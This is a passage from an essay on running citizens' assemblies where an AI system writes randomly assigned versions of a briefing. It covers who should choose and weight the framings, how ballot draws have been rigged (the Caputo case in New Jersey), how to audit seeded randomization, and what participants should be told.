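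Leaving the choice to the AI system would take little effort, but the system could add weight to an argument by writing more versions of it. Randomizing also can't restore a point that the model leaves out of every version. The developer may have its own interest in the result, for example if the assembly is discussing how to regulate AI. It could also update the model between the test and the event. Organizers can limit these risks by fixing the number of versions in advance, having people approve the final texts, and allowing no changes after that.

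Alternatively, supporters and opponents of the proposal could each control half of the weight. A side would then gain nothing by submitting near-copies, because all of its texts share the same half. Each side also knows its own case well, but has a reason to submit whatever text moves the most votes. If the opponents replaced B with a framing that produced only 35% support, the average would fall from 52.5% to 50%. Both sides' texts would need independent fact-checking, and each side should have a chance to answer the other's.

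A right of veto would be riskier than a right of reply, because a side could use a veto to remove its opponents' best argument. Walgrave and colleagues report that the designers of some voting advice sites let parties veto statements or negotiate their wording. The two sides may also neglect the same people. For example, supporters and opponents of an airport expansion might all live in the city and overlook the villages under the flight path. With more than two sides, a group could gain weight by splitting into two organizations, just as a framing can gain weight through near-copies.

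The members have a strong claim to choose the framings, since they will be the ones voting. But they would have to read all the framings to choose, so randomly assigning each member one framing afterwards would achieve little. A separate panel, picked by lottery from the same population, could choose instead. A majority of the panel might exclude arguments that matter mainly to a minority, so the organizers could include any accurate framing that at least a tenth of the panel supports.

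An electoral commission or other outside body has less at stake in the proposal and can hear complaints from everyone. But it may have its own leanings, especially if a government with a view on the proposal appoints it. Its test may also be too narrow. In Houston, the appeals court considered whether the wording was clear enough, not whether it was slanted, and ruled two years after the vote. An outside body would be a better check if it had to publish its reasons and decide before the briefing.

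Dividing these powers seems best. The two sides could write most of the framings, a panel picked by lottery could add what they missed, and an outside body could rule on complaints about accuracy. The organizers would only run the draw. This is a lot of work for a minor local issue, but it would be reasonable for a decision as contentious as Houston's.

### Checking the draw

A fair set of framings doesn't help if somebody rigs the draw. The best-known suspicious draws are those of Nicholas Caputo, clerk of Essex County, New Jersey, from 1961 to 1991. According to Gothamist's *It's hard to tell the 'county line' is gone*, he drew the Democrats for the top of the general election ballot 40 times out of 41, and critics called him "the man with the golden arm". The chance of the Democrats winning at least 40 of 41 fair draws between two parties is about 1 in 52 billion.

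Legal challenges had little effect. A court record on Leagle shows that in 1977 a judge found Caputo's draw for a primary election unlawful and ordered a new one with cards instead of capsules, and that Caputo appealed. Mary Mochary, the Republican candidate for the US Senate, sued him after the August 1984 draw. Raw Story's *Republican sues over 'statistical impossibility' of NJ Democrats' winning streak* reports that the state's supreme court declared the case moot in July 1985 because the election was over.

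New Jersey Globe's *Ballot draw day* quotes Justice Robert Clifford, who marveled at this "otherworldly coincidence" but acknowledged that the clerk had apparently complied with the law. Its writer, another plaintiff, suspected Caputo had frozen a capsule or marked it with a fingernail, but still doesn't know how he did it.

California also draws capsules from a container, and does so in public. Caputo's record suggests that the equipment is not enough to ensure a fair draw if one person who may have an interest in the result does the drawing. Having several people take part, including some from each side, would make cheating harder.

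A statistical audit can detect a rigged draw only if there are enough draws to examine. A fair draw between two parties favors a given party five times in a row once in 32 tries, and ten times in a row once in 1,024. If an assembly makes one draw for all participants, auditors have no series to test. Randomizing each participant separately provides more evidence, because auditors can check whether people with different opinions had the same chance of receiving each framing.

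Suppose 50 of the 100 members supported the proposal in a survey before the briefing, and the organizers gave framing A to 50 members. A fair draw would give A to about 25 of the supporters, and to 35 or more only about once in 17,000 tries. A count of 35 or more would therefore be strong evidence of rigging, but 30 would not. Auditors also can't check whether the draw was balanced on characteristics that nobody recorded beforehand, so they might miss a draw that targeted members who are easily swayed by framing.

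Julia Sass Rubin, an election researcher quoted in Gothamist, recommends randomizing names by computer in each voting district and making county clerks nonpartisan. People can't watch a computer draw the way they can watch someone reach into a drum, but they can repeat it. Programs that produce random assignments usually start from a number called a seed, and anyone who runs the same program with the same seed and list of members gets the same assignments.

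Recording the seed is not enough, because the organizers could try many seeds in private and publish only the one they like. If they knew which 25 members were frame-sensitive and tried 1,000 seeds, there would be an 87% chance that at least one seed would give their preferred framing to 20 or more of the 25. To prevent this, they could first publish the program, the list of members and the framing set, then let members roll dice in public to produce the seed. Anyone could then watch the roll and rerun the program to check the draw.

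Auditors also need to know what the draw decides. On New Jersey's "county line" ballots, candidates endorsed by a party's county organization appeared together in one row or column. The Jersey Vindicator's *New Jersey's county line ballot reaches the end of the line* (2026) reports that a judge ordered clerks to stop using this layout for the 2024 Democratic primary, and that the legislature rewrote the law in 2025. Bergen County kept fighting the case, but under terms the Jersey Vindicator describes, it can no longer use the draw for one race to place a whole group of endorsed candidates. Under the old method, all the endorsed candidates would have benefited from winning a single draw, even if that draw was perfectly random. An assembly would have a similar problem if one draw decided which side's framing members read on every proposal.

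### What participants should be told

Before members read anything, organizers should tell them that an AI system wrote several versions of the briefing and that each member gets one at random. Members then have less reason to read the writer's opinion into the wording, but the experiments with search rankings and targeted ads suggest that telling them won't remove the framing effect.

Members also need to know who chose the framing set, what weight each framing has, and why. De la Cuesta and colleagues quote the same advice for conjoint experiments from Hainmueller and others, who say researchers should always state their weights and justify them convincingly. They recommend equal weights as the default. For an assembly, saying that each side controls half the weight would be more informative than saying that all five texts have an equal chance.

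Members should also know when they can read the other versions. If organizers hold these back until after a private poll, they should say so at the start.

When organizers publish the results for each framing, they can also estimate the weight at which the outcome would change, which is 40% for framing A in the running example. With 50 readers per framing, that estimate could be wrong by about 40 percentage points in either direction, so they should describe it as a rough guide.

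They should also publish the framings they rejected, with their reasons.
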